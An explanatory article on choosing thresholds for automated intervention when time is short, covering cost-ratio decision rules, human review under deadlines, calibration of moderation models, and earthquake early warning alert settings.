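# Setting intervention thresholds for automated systems when time is short and mistakes cannot be undone

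## What an intervention threshold is and what a deadline changes

An intervention threshold is the score or measurement above which an automated system acts or passes the matter to a person. Earthquake warning networks use one for sending alerts, and stock exchanges use one for halting trade. Social media platforms have several, for removing posts and for sending them to moderators. Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) set thresholds for interrupting an agent whose behaviour looks dangerous. Someone has to choose each threshold, and because no detector separates true cases from harmless ones perfectly, that choice determines how many false alarms and missed cases the system will produce.

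Engineers, statisticians and physicians worked out decades ago how to set an intervention threshold when there is time for a second look. The problem is harder when the window, the short period in which acting can still change the outcome, closes before anyone can finish a careful check. Waiting then carries its own risk, and nobody may be able to repair the damage from either acting wrongly or failing to act. The theory for this case builds on the ordinary one, and most of it needs only a little algebra.

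### Scores, errors and base rates

Most of these systems contain a classifier, a program that sorts items into true cases and everything else. It gives each item a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the item is to be a true case. The system intervenes when the score passes a set value, called the threshold. A false positive is an unnecessary intervention, such as the removal of a harmless post. A false negative is a true case that the system missed. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

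How likely a flag is to be correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything the system examines. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of true cases, wrongly flags 5% of everything else, and examines 10,000 items.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 90 | 900 |
| False negatives | 10 | 100 |
| False positives | 495 | 450 |
| Harmless items left alone | 9,405 | 8,550 |
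| Share of flags that are true cases | 15% | 67% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. At a base rate of 1%, it produces 585 flags, and about five in six are wrong because 5% of the many harmless items outnumber all the true cases. At 10%, it produces 1,350 flags, and two in three are right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating AI programs that write software, says that a percentage alone is not a policy and recommends that operators use the real volume and base rate to convert any flag rate into an expected number of cases for human reviewers.

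A threshold on scores also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies, so about 80% of items scored 0.8 should be true cases. If calibration is bad, a threshold of 0.2 could correspond to a real probability of 0.05 or of 0.6, and the operator would not know which. Good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a weather forecast that assigns every day the same average chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone make a decision.

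Moderation models are often badly calibrated. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six general-purpose language models and four dedicated moderation models the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful and half benign. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. They also erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. These are small open models, and the strongest current systems presumably do better. Still, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar weakness in specialised moderation models that sort content very well. Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers in that comparison, but it had a high rate of wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence, the range where an operator would be most tempted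 to let a system act alone.

Hu corrected much of the problem with temperature scaling, which fits only one number per model to stretch or compress all of its scores around 0.5. Calibration error fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. The method doesn't change any decision made at a threshold of 0.5, so a test at that threshold would show no improvement. But it moves items across any other threshold, and thresholds for serious harms are rarely set at 0.5.

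### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that an item is a true case, C_fn the harm of a false negative and C_fp the harm of a false positive. Leaving the item alone costs nothing if it is harmless and C_fn if it is a true case, which comes to p·C_fn on average. Acting costs nothing if the item is a true case and C_fp if it is harmless, or (1−p)·C_fp on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

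p·C_fn > (1−p)·C_fp

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The threshold here depends only on the ratio of the harm of a false negative to the harm of a false positive. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false negative is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. If a false negative is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01.

Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it can be right to act on an item that is probably harmless, which many people find odd. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth about $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs $20 because it annoys a customer. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of its value, and approving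 a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A classifier therefore needs different thresholds for items with different stakes.

Elkan also warned against measuring the costs of decisions from different baselines. A well-known data set on bank loans came with a table in which turning away a good borrower cost 1, lending to a bad one cost 5, and both correct decisions cost nothing. The table is incoherent because it assigns a refusal a cost of 1 or 0 depending on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank keeps the same money either way. Teams can easily make the same mistake in a crisis, when one counts the harm it prevented and another counts the harm it caused.

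Suppose that, in the table above, a false positive counts as a loss of 1 and a false negative as a loss of 4. At a base rate of 1%, acting on every flag is then worse than doing nothing, which accuracy figures alone would not show. Acting produces a loss of 495 from false positives and 40 from false negatives, 535 in total, while doing nothing produces a loss of 400. Only 15% of the flags are true cases, below the threshold of 0.2, so the operator would do better to switch off automatic action on that flag or require a higher score. At a base rate of 10%, acting is better, with a loss of 850 compared with 4,000 for doing nothing.

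In practice nobody knows exactly how much harm each kind of mistake would do, or what the base rate is. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a blog post that models a building's sprinklers, works out what happens if the person setting the threshold misjudges the odds of a fire by a factor of 20. Underestimating the odds can do far more damage than overestimating them, because overreacting causes at most one needless soaking each time, whereas underreacting can mean losing the building. The gap is widest where fire is very unlikely and very destructive. This argument works for sprinklers but not where a needless intervention can itself be a catastrophe.

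### Adding a reviewer and a clock

Most systems can also ask a person. The theory goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) restate the rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. Under it, a system abstains whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Chow treated all errors as equally bad, and later authors extended the rule to errors of unequal severity.

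Human review is a person's check of a flagged item, before or after the system acts. Suppose that it costs k and that the reviewer is always right, which real reviewers under pressure are not. Chow's rule has no clock in it, so add one: while the item waits, a share s of the preventable harm happens anyway. For a post that finds most of its readers within hours, s is large even if the queue is short. Review then costs

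k + p·s·C_fn

because the operator always pays for the reviewer's time and, if the item is a true case, also bears the harm done in the queue. Comparing this with the other two options gives a lower and an upper limit. Review beats leaving the item alone when p is above k / ((1−s)·C_fn). It beats acting at once when p is below (C_fp − k) / (C_fp + s·C_fn). Items between the two limits should go to a person.

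Take C_fp = 1, C_fn = 4 and k = 0.1, so that a check costs a tenth as much as a wrongful intervention.

| Share of harm done while waiting (s) | Send to review from | System acts alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | never | 0.2 |

With no hurry, almost everything doubtful goes to the reviewer, and the system acts alone only when it is at least 90% sure. When half the harm happens in the queue (s = 0.5), the threshold for acting alone drops to 0.3, even though both errors are judged as bad as before. At s = 0.875, the upper and lower limits of the review range meet at 0.2, leaving only the plain cost-ratio rule. At s = 0.9, an item with p = 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.8 if the system either acts or does nothing, and 0.82 if it asks for review. In general, review is worth having for some items only if k·(1/C_fp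 + 1/C_fn) is smaller than 1−s.

An operator who cuts the threshold for automatic action from 0.9 to 0.3 in an emergency may be just as careful about false positives as before. Human review was protecting people from those errors, and the deadline removes part of that protection. The threshold for sending an item to review also rises. An item with p = 0.04 is worth reviewing when there is plenty of time, but should be left alone when half the harm will be done before anyone looks.

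Physicians have used a similar structure for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that this derivation leads to too little testing because it treats every test result as yes or no, when many are graded. Human review is probably also worth somewhat more than the table implies, because a moderator who can report "almost certainly fine" or "cannot tell" gives the operator more information than a yes-or-no verdict would.

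A minute of a moderator's time and an injury to a stranger are hard to measure in the same units. Franc and colleagues analysed two ways to avoid the comparison. An operator can set a maximum error rate and automate as much as possible within it, or set the share of items the system must handle alone and minimise the errors among those. They proved that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, which ranks items by expected error and sends the worst ones to a person. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can use the second version without choosing a value for k, but the results depend on how good the ranking is. In Hu's tests, withdrawing the least confident decisions lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, but by very different amounts.

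The same calculation applies to an AI agent that must either carry out its own decision or escalate it, meaning pass it to a person with more authority or expertise. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved that a well-calibrated agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the person's labour cost to the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong action costs four times as much as the person's labour, the threshold is 75%. They also proved that a constant bias in the agent's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount, so an agent that overrates its probability of being right by 10 points will, in effect, act on its own from 65%.

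They then measured the thresholds that eight language models used in practice, on tasks such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. The accuracy at which a model handed over half of its decisions ran from 53% to more than 100%, meaning that some models still handed over most decisions when told that the prediction was almost sure to be right. Neither the size of a model nor its family predicted its threshold. In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. Telling the smaller Qwen model that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking raised the share of cases in which it chose correctly between the two only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Combining that instruction with extended reasoning raised the figure to 78.8%. Training the model on worked examples of the calculation raised it to 100%, as long as the prompt contained an accuracy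 figure. When the experimenters removed that figure, the trained model invented one and its score fell to about 84%, which suggests that getting a trustworthy p is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Review does not have to come before action. A provisional action is an intervention that the operator means to reverse if review finds it wrong, such as a pause or a temporary block. Let s_a be the share of harm that a true case does during review if the system leaves it alone, and s_b the share of its harm that a wrongful block does before somebody lifts it. Waiting for the reviewer costs k + p·s_a·C_fn, and blocking first costs k + (1−p)·s_b·C_fp. The reviewer's fee appears on both sides and cancels, so blocking first is better when

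(1−p)·s_b·C_fp < p·s_a·C_fn

This is the cost-ratio rule again, except that each harm now counts only to the extent that it happens during the review.

In the worked example, suppose that s_a is 0.9, the case in which review was never worthwhile, and that a wrongful block does only a tenth of its harm before the reviewer lifts it. Blocking first is now better than waiting at any probability above 0.027. A temporary block followed by review is the best of all the options, including doing nothing and blocking permanently, at probabilities from about 0.05 to about 0.89. Provisional blocking therefore makes human review worthwhile again despite the deadline. If a wrongful block does 90% of its harm before anyone can lift it, however, provisional blocking is never worth the reviewer's time, and the single threshold of 0.2 applies again.

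The result therefore depends on s_b, which varies with what the operator blocks and when. Holding a bank transfer overnight usually does little lasting harm. Blocking an announcement of a protest that starts in two hours does nearly all its harm within those two hours, and an apology the next morning does not undo it. Some interventions, such as stopping a process halfway, do damage that lifting them does not repair. The calculation also assumes that someone reviews the block, because a temporary block that nobody reviews becomes permanent.

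Courts faced this problem long before platforms did. A preliminary injunction is an order that holds until a trial can establish who is right, and the judge has to grant or refuse it on an incomplete record. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that the judge must "choose the course of action that will minimize the costs of being mistaken". Under the opinion's formula, the judge should grant the order only if P × H_p exceeds (1−P) × H_d, where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H_p is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant while the order is in force. Neither H_p nor H_d includes harm that a later payment can make good.

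A supplier of surgical staplers had tried to end its contract with a distributor, which held unsold staplers with an estimated value of between $10 million and almost $30 million. The distributor stood to lose only money, but the loss was irreparable because the supplier was insolvent and would probably not have paid a later award of damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the supplier's losses from the order. Posner did not present the formula as a new legal standard, and he conceded that judges usually cannot put numbers on its terms. The formula helps them focus on the interval before trial instead of the whole dispute. Operators of automated systems need the same focus on the interim when they ask whether a temporary block is "proportionate" to an unproven offence.

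### Irreversibility on one side and on both

A common intuition is that a decision-maker in doubt should avoid irreversible steps. Its best-known formal basis is in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in certain important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of an activity, and that good policy will then generally restrict it. For example, once a developer has built on a wild valley, nobody can restore it. If the government leaves the valley wild for now, it can still allow building next year, when it may know more about the valley's value. Economists call the extra benefit of being able to use this later information quasi-option value.

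The argument depends on waiting being the choice that keeps the other one open. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a case in which acting does this instead. A polluted lake may be near a point of no return. If the authority controls the pollution now and later learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the fish die out, later control cannot bring them back. Fisher and Hanemann define a critical period as one in which, if the authority fails to act, it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. Information that arrives after that has no economic value because it can no longer change any decision. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to act at once. For weaker kinds of irreversibility, such as damage that sets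 in after a delay, they found that this prospect could favour either acting or waiting.

Acting and waiting often both have permanent consequences. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that environmental rules force firms to spend money they will never recover, on smokestack scrubbers for instance, which is a reason to wait. The damage from not acting may also be permanent, which is a reason to act early. In Pindyck's basic model, where society pays a one-off sunk cost to end emissions, more uncertainty about future harm raises the level of harm at which it should act. Pindyck also reports Charles Kolstad's result that once part of the policy's cost is sunk, uncertainty has an ambiguous effect on how much society should pollute at the start.

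For thresholds, this means irreversibility favours whichever choice can be undone. The operator should wait for review if removing something is permanent and leaving it up is not, and should pause if the harm is permanent and a pause is not. If neither choice can be undone, there is no flexibility left to protect, and the operator should just compare p·C_fn with (1−p)·C_fp. Permanence still matters in that comparison because it makes C_fn or C_fp larger. But an operator who has already given a death its full weight and then demands extra certainty because it cannot be undone has counted its permanence twice. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains in its chapter on quasi-option value that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A system with a deadline should therefore wait only if someone can resolve that ignorance before the deadline.

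### What else moves in a crisis

All these calculations hold the inputs still while the clock changes. In a real emergency several of them move at once.

The base rate usually jumps, and old scores then understate the danger. Elkan proved that the corrected odds, p/(1−p), equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. When the base rate goes from 1% to 10%, every item's odds rise elevenfold, so an item that scored 0.1 before now has a probability of about 0.55. An operator whose cost ratio is still 4 still has a threshold of 0.2 in real probability, and should therefore lower the cut-off on the old scores from 0.2 to about 0.02. An outside observer might suspect that this ninefold drop is a change of policy, but the policy is the same.

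The correction assumes that true cases look the same as before and are only more common. It also requires the operator to know the new base rate, which in the first hours of an emergency is a guess. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that, in medicine, a model needs good calibration only at the decision threshold when the base rate is known, but across the whole range where the threshold might fall when the base rate is uncertain.

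A few new labels can greatly improve a threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a detector that reads from a video model's internal activity whether the model has seen enough footage to answer a question. It set the detector's threshold on data in which half the cases were positive. In seven settings where only 13% to 29% of cases were positive, accuracy was on average 23 percentage points below what the best threshold would have achieved, and resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. In five other settings, where the base rate had not changed, resetting the threshold with eight labels reduced accuracy. Recalibrating in a hurry is therefore a good idea only if the operator has reason to think the base rate has changed.

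A crisis also brings new slogans, images and kinds of attack, which can make calibration fail in ways that correcting for the base rate won't fix. Hu found that dedicated moderation models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose ones and were better calibrated, but several of them missed more harmful content outside the categories their makers had documented. Content from a new emergency is quite likely to fall outside those categories.

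Review capacity, the number of flagged items that reviewers can check properly in a given time, shrinks relative to demand. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds, removing posts above the upper one, leaving up posts below the lower one and reviewing the rest. Lykouris and Weng show that with fixed thresholds, too many borderline posts enter the queue in a surge and all of them wait too long. In a lull, reviewers sit idle while the system misjudges posts just outside the review range. They propose sending a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to the machine exceeds the delay that the post would impose on others, which they estimate from the number of similar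 posts already waiting. In their analysis, the loss from relying on machines alone or people alone grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation, while under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time.

In the worked example, a surge raises both k, since each check now displaces another, and s, since the queue is longer. If k triples to 0.3 while s stays at 0.5, the review range shrinks from 0.05–0.3 to 0.15–0.23. The range is therefore narrowest when there are the most doubtful items. Surges also do harm that appears later. A platform learns which of its decisions were wrong mainly from the posts that people review, so a period of heavy automation leaves it with little evidence about how the automation performed.

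People react to the threshold too. Posters who discover where it is write posts that fall just below it, and the public stops heeding alarms that are mostly false. Reviewers who face a long queue begin to approve without looking, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests recording how often approvals happen without anyone opening the available evidence. The formulas treat C_fp as the same for every error, but the hundredth false alarm in a week can do more harm than the first because it weakens the response to the next true alarm.

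An emergency measure is a stricter setting that an operator switches on for a crisis and intends to switch off afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that any emergency bypass of normal review should have a named owner, a stated reason, a defined scope and a required follow-up. An emergency threshold also needs an exit rule, set in advance, that says when the measure ends, because the base-rate correction works in reverse once the crisis passes. The cut-off of 0.02 was right when one item in ten was a true case. If it stays in place after the base rate returns to 1%, the system will act on items of which about 44 are harmless for every true case, although a cost ratio of 4 justifies no more than four harmless items per true case.

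## Earthquake alerts sent before the size of the quake is known

An earthquake early warning system detects a quake that has already begun and alerts places that the strongest waves have not yet reached. The warning time ranges from zero to a few tens of seconds, too short for scientists or emergency managers to approve an alert (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*). The operator must therefore decide beforehand how strong a sign of danger has to be to trigger one. Seismologists have studied that decision in detail for ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington.

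### From the first waves to a phone

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which usually do little damage, and slower, stronger S-waves, which move at about 3.5 km a second. Electronic signals travel faster than both, so sensors near the epicentre can give people farther away some warning.

*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the current software sends alerts before a quake's final size is known. About 1,400 seismic stations send readings to four processing centres. Once at least four stations have picked up P-waves, a program called EPIC estimates the epicentre and magnitude. Where stations are dense, the first alert goes out about 4 to 6 seconds after the quake starts. EPIC uses only the first four or five seconds of P-wave data from each station, so as a quake grows the system relies more on FinDer, a program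 that estimates how much of the fault has broken and keeps using stronger readings as they arrive. For quakes of about magnitude 7 and above, a third program adds satellite measurements of how far the ground has moved.

Another module turns magnitude and distance into predicted shaking on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. MMI 3 is weak, MMI 4 is light, and at about MMI 6 people start to get hurt. USGS publishes a message if the estimates pass set limits, and licensed partners deliver it. Each delivery channel has one threshold for magnitude and another for predicted shaking.

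| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Area alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system for mobile phones | 5.0 | MMI 4 and above |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3 and above |
| Android phones, silent notice | 4.5 | MMI 3 and above |
| Android phones, loud alarm | 4.5 | MMI 5 and above |

Many users receive the alert within 0.5 to 5 seconds of publication, then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on.

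Early magnitude estimates can be badly wrong. A USGS presentation shows that in October 2023, ShakeAlert put a quake near Isleton, California, at magnitude 5.7 after 5 seconds and 4.4 by 21 seconds. The actual magnitude was 4.2. Some of this error comes from a deliberate design choice. An earlier version of EPIC underestimated the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019, partly because it gave too much weight to stations with less than a second of data. Engineers then gave more weight to the stations with the longest records. Estimates now grow faster in large quakes, but McGuire and colleagues found that they tend to peak too high.

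To limit the effect of errors in early magnitude estimates, ShakeAlert has a rule called the Alert Pause. For the first 5 seconds after the initial alert, no alert can reach farther than 100 km from the quake. After that, alerts go out to the full distance that the latest estimate calls for. When a magnitude 5.5 quake struck near Prattville, California, in 2023, the first estimate was 6.4, and five seconds later it was 5.5. The pause kept unnecessary emergency alerts from going to Sacramento. An S-wave takes almost 29 seconds to cover 100 km, so people beyond that distance can usually wait five seconds for a better estimate. People near the epicentre don't have that time, so their alerts are based on the rough estimate.

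### Why waiting uses up the warning

Five seconds of data are enough to correct the size estimate for many moderate quakes, but not to show how large a great one will become. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) says that in the first few seconds "a big earthquake looks just like a small earthquake". *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* reports the same for quakes above magnitude 7.5 after 3 to 5 seconds of data, and attributes it to the way large quakes grow rather than to limits of the instruments. An earlier study with less data suggested otherwise.

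Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, worked out how much warning is possible if nobody can predict a quake's final size. Their idealized system has no delays and perfect information about where the quake is and how much energy it has released so far. They also assumed that a quake still gaining strength is at most half over, which lets the system estimate a magnitude in half the time the quake takes to reach it. The study uses four levels of shaking, with peak accelerations of 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of gravity (%g), which correspond roughly to MMI 4 to 7.

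A magnitude 5 quake lasts about a second, so after half a second the system could warn everyone within 25 km to expect shaking of 2%g. To give the same warning at 100 km, it would have to wait about 4 seconds, until the quake was heading for magnitude 6.7, and the S-wave would still be almost 25 seconds away. But to warn someone 65 km away to expect 10%g, it would have to wait about 18 seconds to be sure that a magnitude 8 was developing. The S-wave covers that distance in 18.6 seconds, so there would be almost no warning time.

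Minson and colleagues checked the timing of strong shaking in 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes. The shaking most often arrived with the S-wave and came later in only 10 to 20% of cases. They then modelled what people often consider the best case for early warning, a magnitude 8 quake that starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards to San Francisco.

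| Alert San Francisco when predicted shaking reaches | Warning before shaking of that strength arrives |
|---|---|
| 2%g | 48 s |
| 5%g | 33 s |
| 10%g | 19 s |
| 20%g | 8 s |

These times leave out all delays. McGuire and colleagues assume that data transmission and alert delivery together typically take about 5 seconds, which would cut the 8-second warning to 3 seconds, too little time to get under a table. The 48-second warning goes out about 20 seconds into the rupture, when the quake is at magnitude 7 and more likely to stop than to reach San Francisco. Most people who get warnings that early will not be hurt by the quake.

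A low threshold doesn't help everyone. In replays of real earthquakes, McGuire and colleagues found that alerts usually come too late within about 30 km of the epicentre, and roughly 70% of the recording sites with the most violent shaking (MMI 8 to 10) were in that zone. Warning times also vary a lot within a single quake. In the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, places that reached MMI 8 had between 0 and 12 seconds of warning.

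### Why matching the alert to the danger misses most damage

In the 2019 study, Minson and colleagues tested how accurate alerts would be if a system knew the exact magnitude and extent of every quake from the moment it began and could perfectly predict the median shaking at the user's location. The actual shaking would still vary around that median by about a factor of two, because faults, rock and soil differ. They ran this imaginary system on a simulated 480,000 years of earthquakes for four Californian cities and on a generic set of 10 million quakes scattered at random. The proportions of correct, false and missed alerts were similar throughout.

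A user who suffers damage at 20%g would naturally choose to get an alert whenever the predicted shaking is 20%g or more. In the generic set, this user received an alert for only 28% of damaging quakes, and 31% of the alerts were false, even with a system far better than anyone can build.

Most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that were not expected to do damage, because smaller earthquakes are much more common. One step down in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times as common but only halves the shaking at a given distance. For every quake with a predicted 20%g, there are therefore about ten with a predicted 10%g. About 16% of those ten, or 1.6 quakes on average, will exceed 20%g. Half of the quakes predicted to reach 20%g will exceed it, which adds only 0.5.

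An early warning system at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples, shows the same tendency, with missed alerts outnumbering false ones at all three intensity thresholds reported in *One-second-lead earthquake warning and impact assessment at Campi Flegrei*. At the highest threshold, every alert was correct, but the system missed half the events. At the middle one, it caught 80% of events, and 84% of its alerts were correct.

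### What a low threshold saves, and for whom

A user who suffers damage at 20%g can choose to act on predictions of weaker shaking. If a 10% chance of damage is enough, the alert goes out at a predicted 8.2%g and catches 73% of damaging quakes, but 70% of alerts are false. If the user requires a 90% chance, the alert goes out only at a predicted 48.6%g. Only 6% of those alerts are false, but the user misses 98% of damaging quakes.

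To compare such settings, Minson and colleagues put a price on each outcome. Let C_a be the cost of taking protective action and C_d the damage that it prevents. With N_c correct, N_m missed and N_f false alerts, the user pays

C_a·N_c + C_d·N_m + C_a·N_f

Without any warning system, the cost would be C_d·(N_c + N_m), so the saving is

C_d·N_c − C_a·(N_c + N_f)

A perfect system would catch every damaging quake and send no false alerts. The user would still pay for the precaution each time, so even then the saving is only (C_d − C_a)·(N_c + N_m). Now write f for false alerts per correct alert, m for missed alerts per correct alert, and r for C_d/C_a. Dividing the actual saving by the perfect one, and then top and bottom by C_a·N_c, gives

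(r − 1 − f) / ((r − 1)·(1 + m)) = (1 − f/(r − 1)) / (1 + m)

In the supplement, Minson and colleagues define this quantity as the share of the maximum possible saving. The share of all losses that the system prevents is smaller, and equals this quantity multiplied by (r − 1)/r. The main text illustrates the difference with a printing company whose presses jam in strong shaking. A jam costs $1,000 and an orderly shutdown costs $200, so r is 5, and even perfect warnings could save at most 80% of the losses.

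For a person who only has to get under a desk, r might be 100. The 10% setting produces 70 false alerts for every 30 correct ones, so f is 2.33. It misses 27 quakes for every 73 it catches, so m is 0.37. The share saved is (1 − 2.33/99)/1.37, or 71%. For a factory whose shutdown costs half as much as the damage, r is 2, and the same setting gives (1 − 2.33/1)/1.37, or −97%, so the factory would be much better off without the warnings. The table applies the formula to all three settings and adds the printer.

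| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | f | m | Share saved, r = 100 | Share saved, r = 5 | Share saved, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 | 49 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 2.6 | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.33 | 0.37 | 71% | 30% | −97% |

The cost-ratio rule is consistent with this. Under it, acting is worthwhile when the chance of damage exceeds 1/r, which is 50% for the factory, 20% for the printer and 1% for the person with the desk. For that person, the alert should go out when predicted shaking reaches about 4%g, a fifth of the level that does damage.

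Minson and colleagues conclude that early warning is most useful to people who can tolerate false alerts, and that these people should act even when the predicted shaking is weak. It may not suit nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. All these figures assume that every alert arrives in time, so real savings will be lower. But low thresholds also produce the earliest alerts, according to the 2018 study, which is another reason to set them low.

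### How far below the level of concern

A public system has one alert threshold for millions of people, so its operators must decide how low to set it for everyone. In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022) tested thresholds against maps of the shaking in 143 West Coast earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. For each target shaking level between MMI 4 and MMI 6, they looked for the threshold that best balanced missed alerts against what they call precautionary alerts, which go to people whose shaking stays below the target.

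When the alert level equalled the target, the alerted area was too small even if the magnitude and location were accurate, because ShakeAlert draws its areas from median predictions. Lowering the alert level widened the area, which Saunders explained in a seminar amounts to building the uncertainty of the shaking prediction into it. The best levels gave the longest warnings and as many correct alerts as possible, while keeping most precautionary alerts to places that would probably still feel some shaking. That limit is sensible because a person who feels a mild tremor after an alert at least knows there was an earthquake.

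McGuire and colleagues found that lowering the alert threshold from MMI 5 to MMI 4 makes a large difference to warning time. At MMI 5, with 5 seconds of delays, only about 25% of strongly shaken sites get more than 10 seconds of warning in magnitude 6 to 7 quakes on land. Lowering the threshold further to MMI 3 adds almost no warning time but typically makes the alerted area three to five times larger. On this evidence, MMI 4 looks like the better setting for a loud public alarm, and the apps that alert at MMI 3 disturb many more people for little gain in safety.

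Operators also have some room to raise the other threshold, the minimum magnitude. McGuire and colleagues found that it could be raised to about 5.5 without worsening performance in large earthquakes. Large quakes pass 5.5 within seconds, so a higher minimum would mainly remove alerts for small ones. A small quake can do damage near its epicentre, but alerts rarely reach those places in time.

Simulations of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye support using low intensity thresholds for alerts in the largest quakes. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* reports that, with a dense sensor network, the EPIC algorithm could have issued its first alert 4 seconds into the magnitude 7.8 shock. Its early estimates were only about magnitude 7, but alerting at a Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) of 3 or 4 would have given places that later suffered MMI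 6 to 8 up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning.

### Whether people keep responding

The savings formula, like the cost-ratio rule, treats every false alert as equally harmful, so it leaves out any loss of trust. McGuire and colleagues expect heavy over-alerting to cause "alert fatigue", but write that its consequences for earthquake warning are not yet well understood.

The best-known evidence that false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings is about tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Later surveys suggest otherwise. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) questioned more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and was not correlated with people's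 estimates of that share. The surveys don't overturn the earlier result, because they rely on what people report, while casualty records reflect what people did. The tornado findings may not apply equally to earthquake alerts, though, because a family may have to stay in a shelter for half an hour or more after a tornado warning, but only a few seconds under a table after an earthquake alert.

The formula can at least show how much fatigue it would take to make low alerting a mistake. Suppose people who ignore alerts have neither the burden nor the benefit of taking precautions, so savings shrink in proportion to the number who respond. For the person with r = 100, moving from the 50% setting to the 10% setting raises the saving from 28% to 71%. The low setting is better unless it drives away more than about 60% of those who would otherwise have responded. For a user like the printer, a loss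 of about 18% would be enough to make the low setting worse, although alert fatigue doesn't affect a machine that shuts down automatically.

Few studies have measured how many earthquake alerts people will tolerate, and people mostly ask for more. During the Ridgecrest earthquakes, Los Angeles had an app that sent alerts for shaking of MMI 4 or higher. Shaking in the city was weaker than that, so the app correctly sent no alert, and residents complained. Officials announced a lower threshold of MMI 3 the next day, Popular Science reported.

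An Israeli study, summarized in PreventionWeb's *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off*, used records of indirect injuries during missile attacks to estimate how many people would hurt themselves reacting to unnecessary earthquake alerts. It estimated that early, uncertain alerts would lead to much less harm from injuries than delayed ones. People who answered the study's questionnaire after the 2023 earthquakes in nearby Türkiye also preferred urgent alerts, even if they were uncertain. They may well have been more patient with alarms so soon after a catastrophe than they would be after several years of alarms without a serious earthquake.

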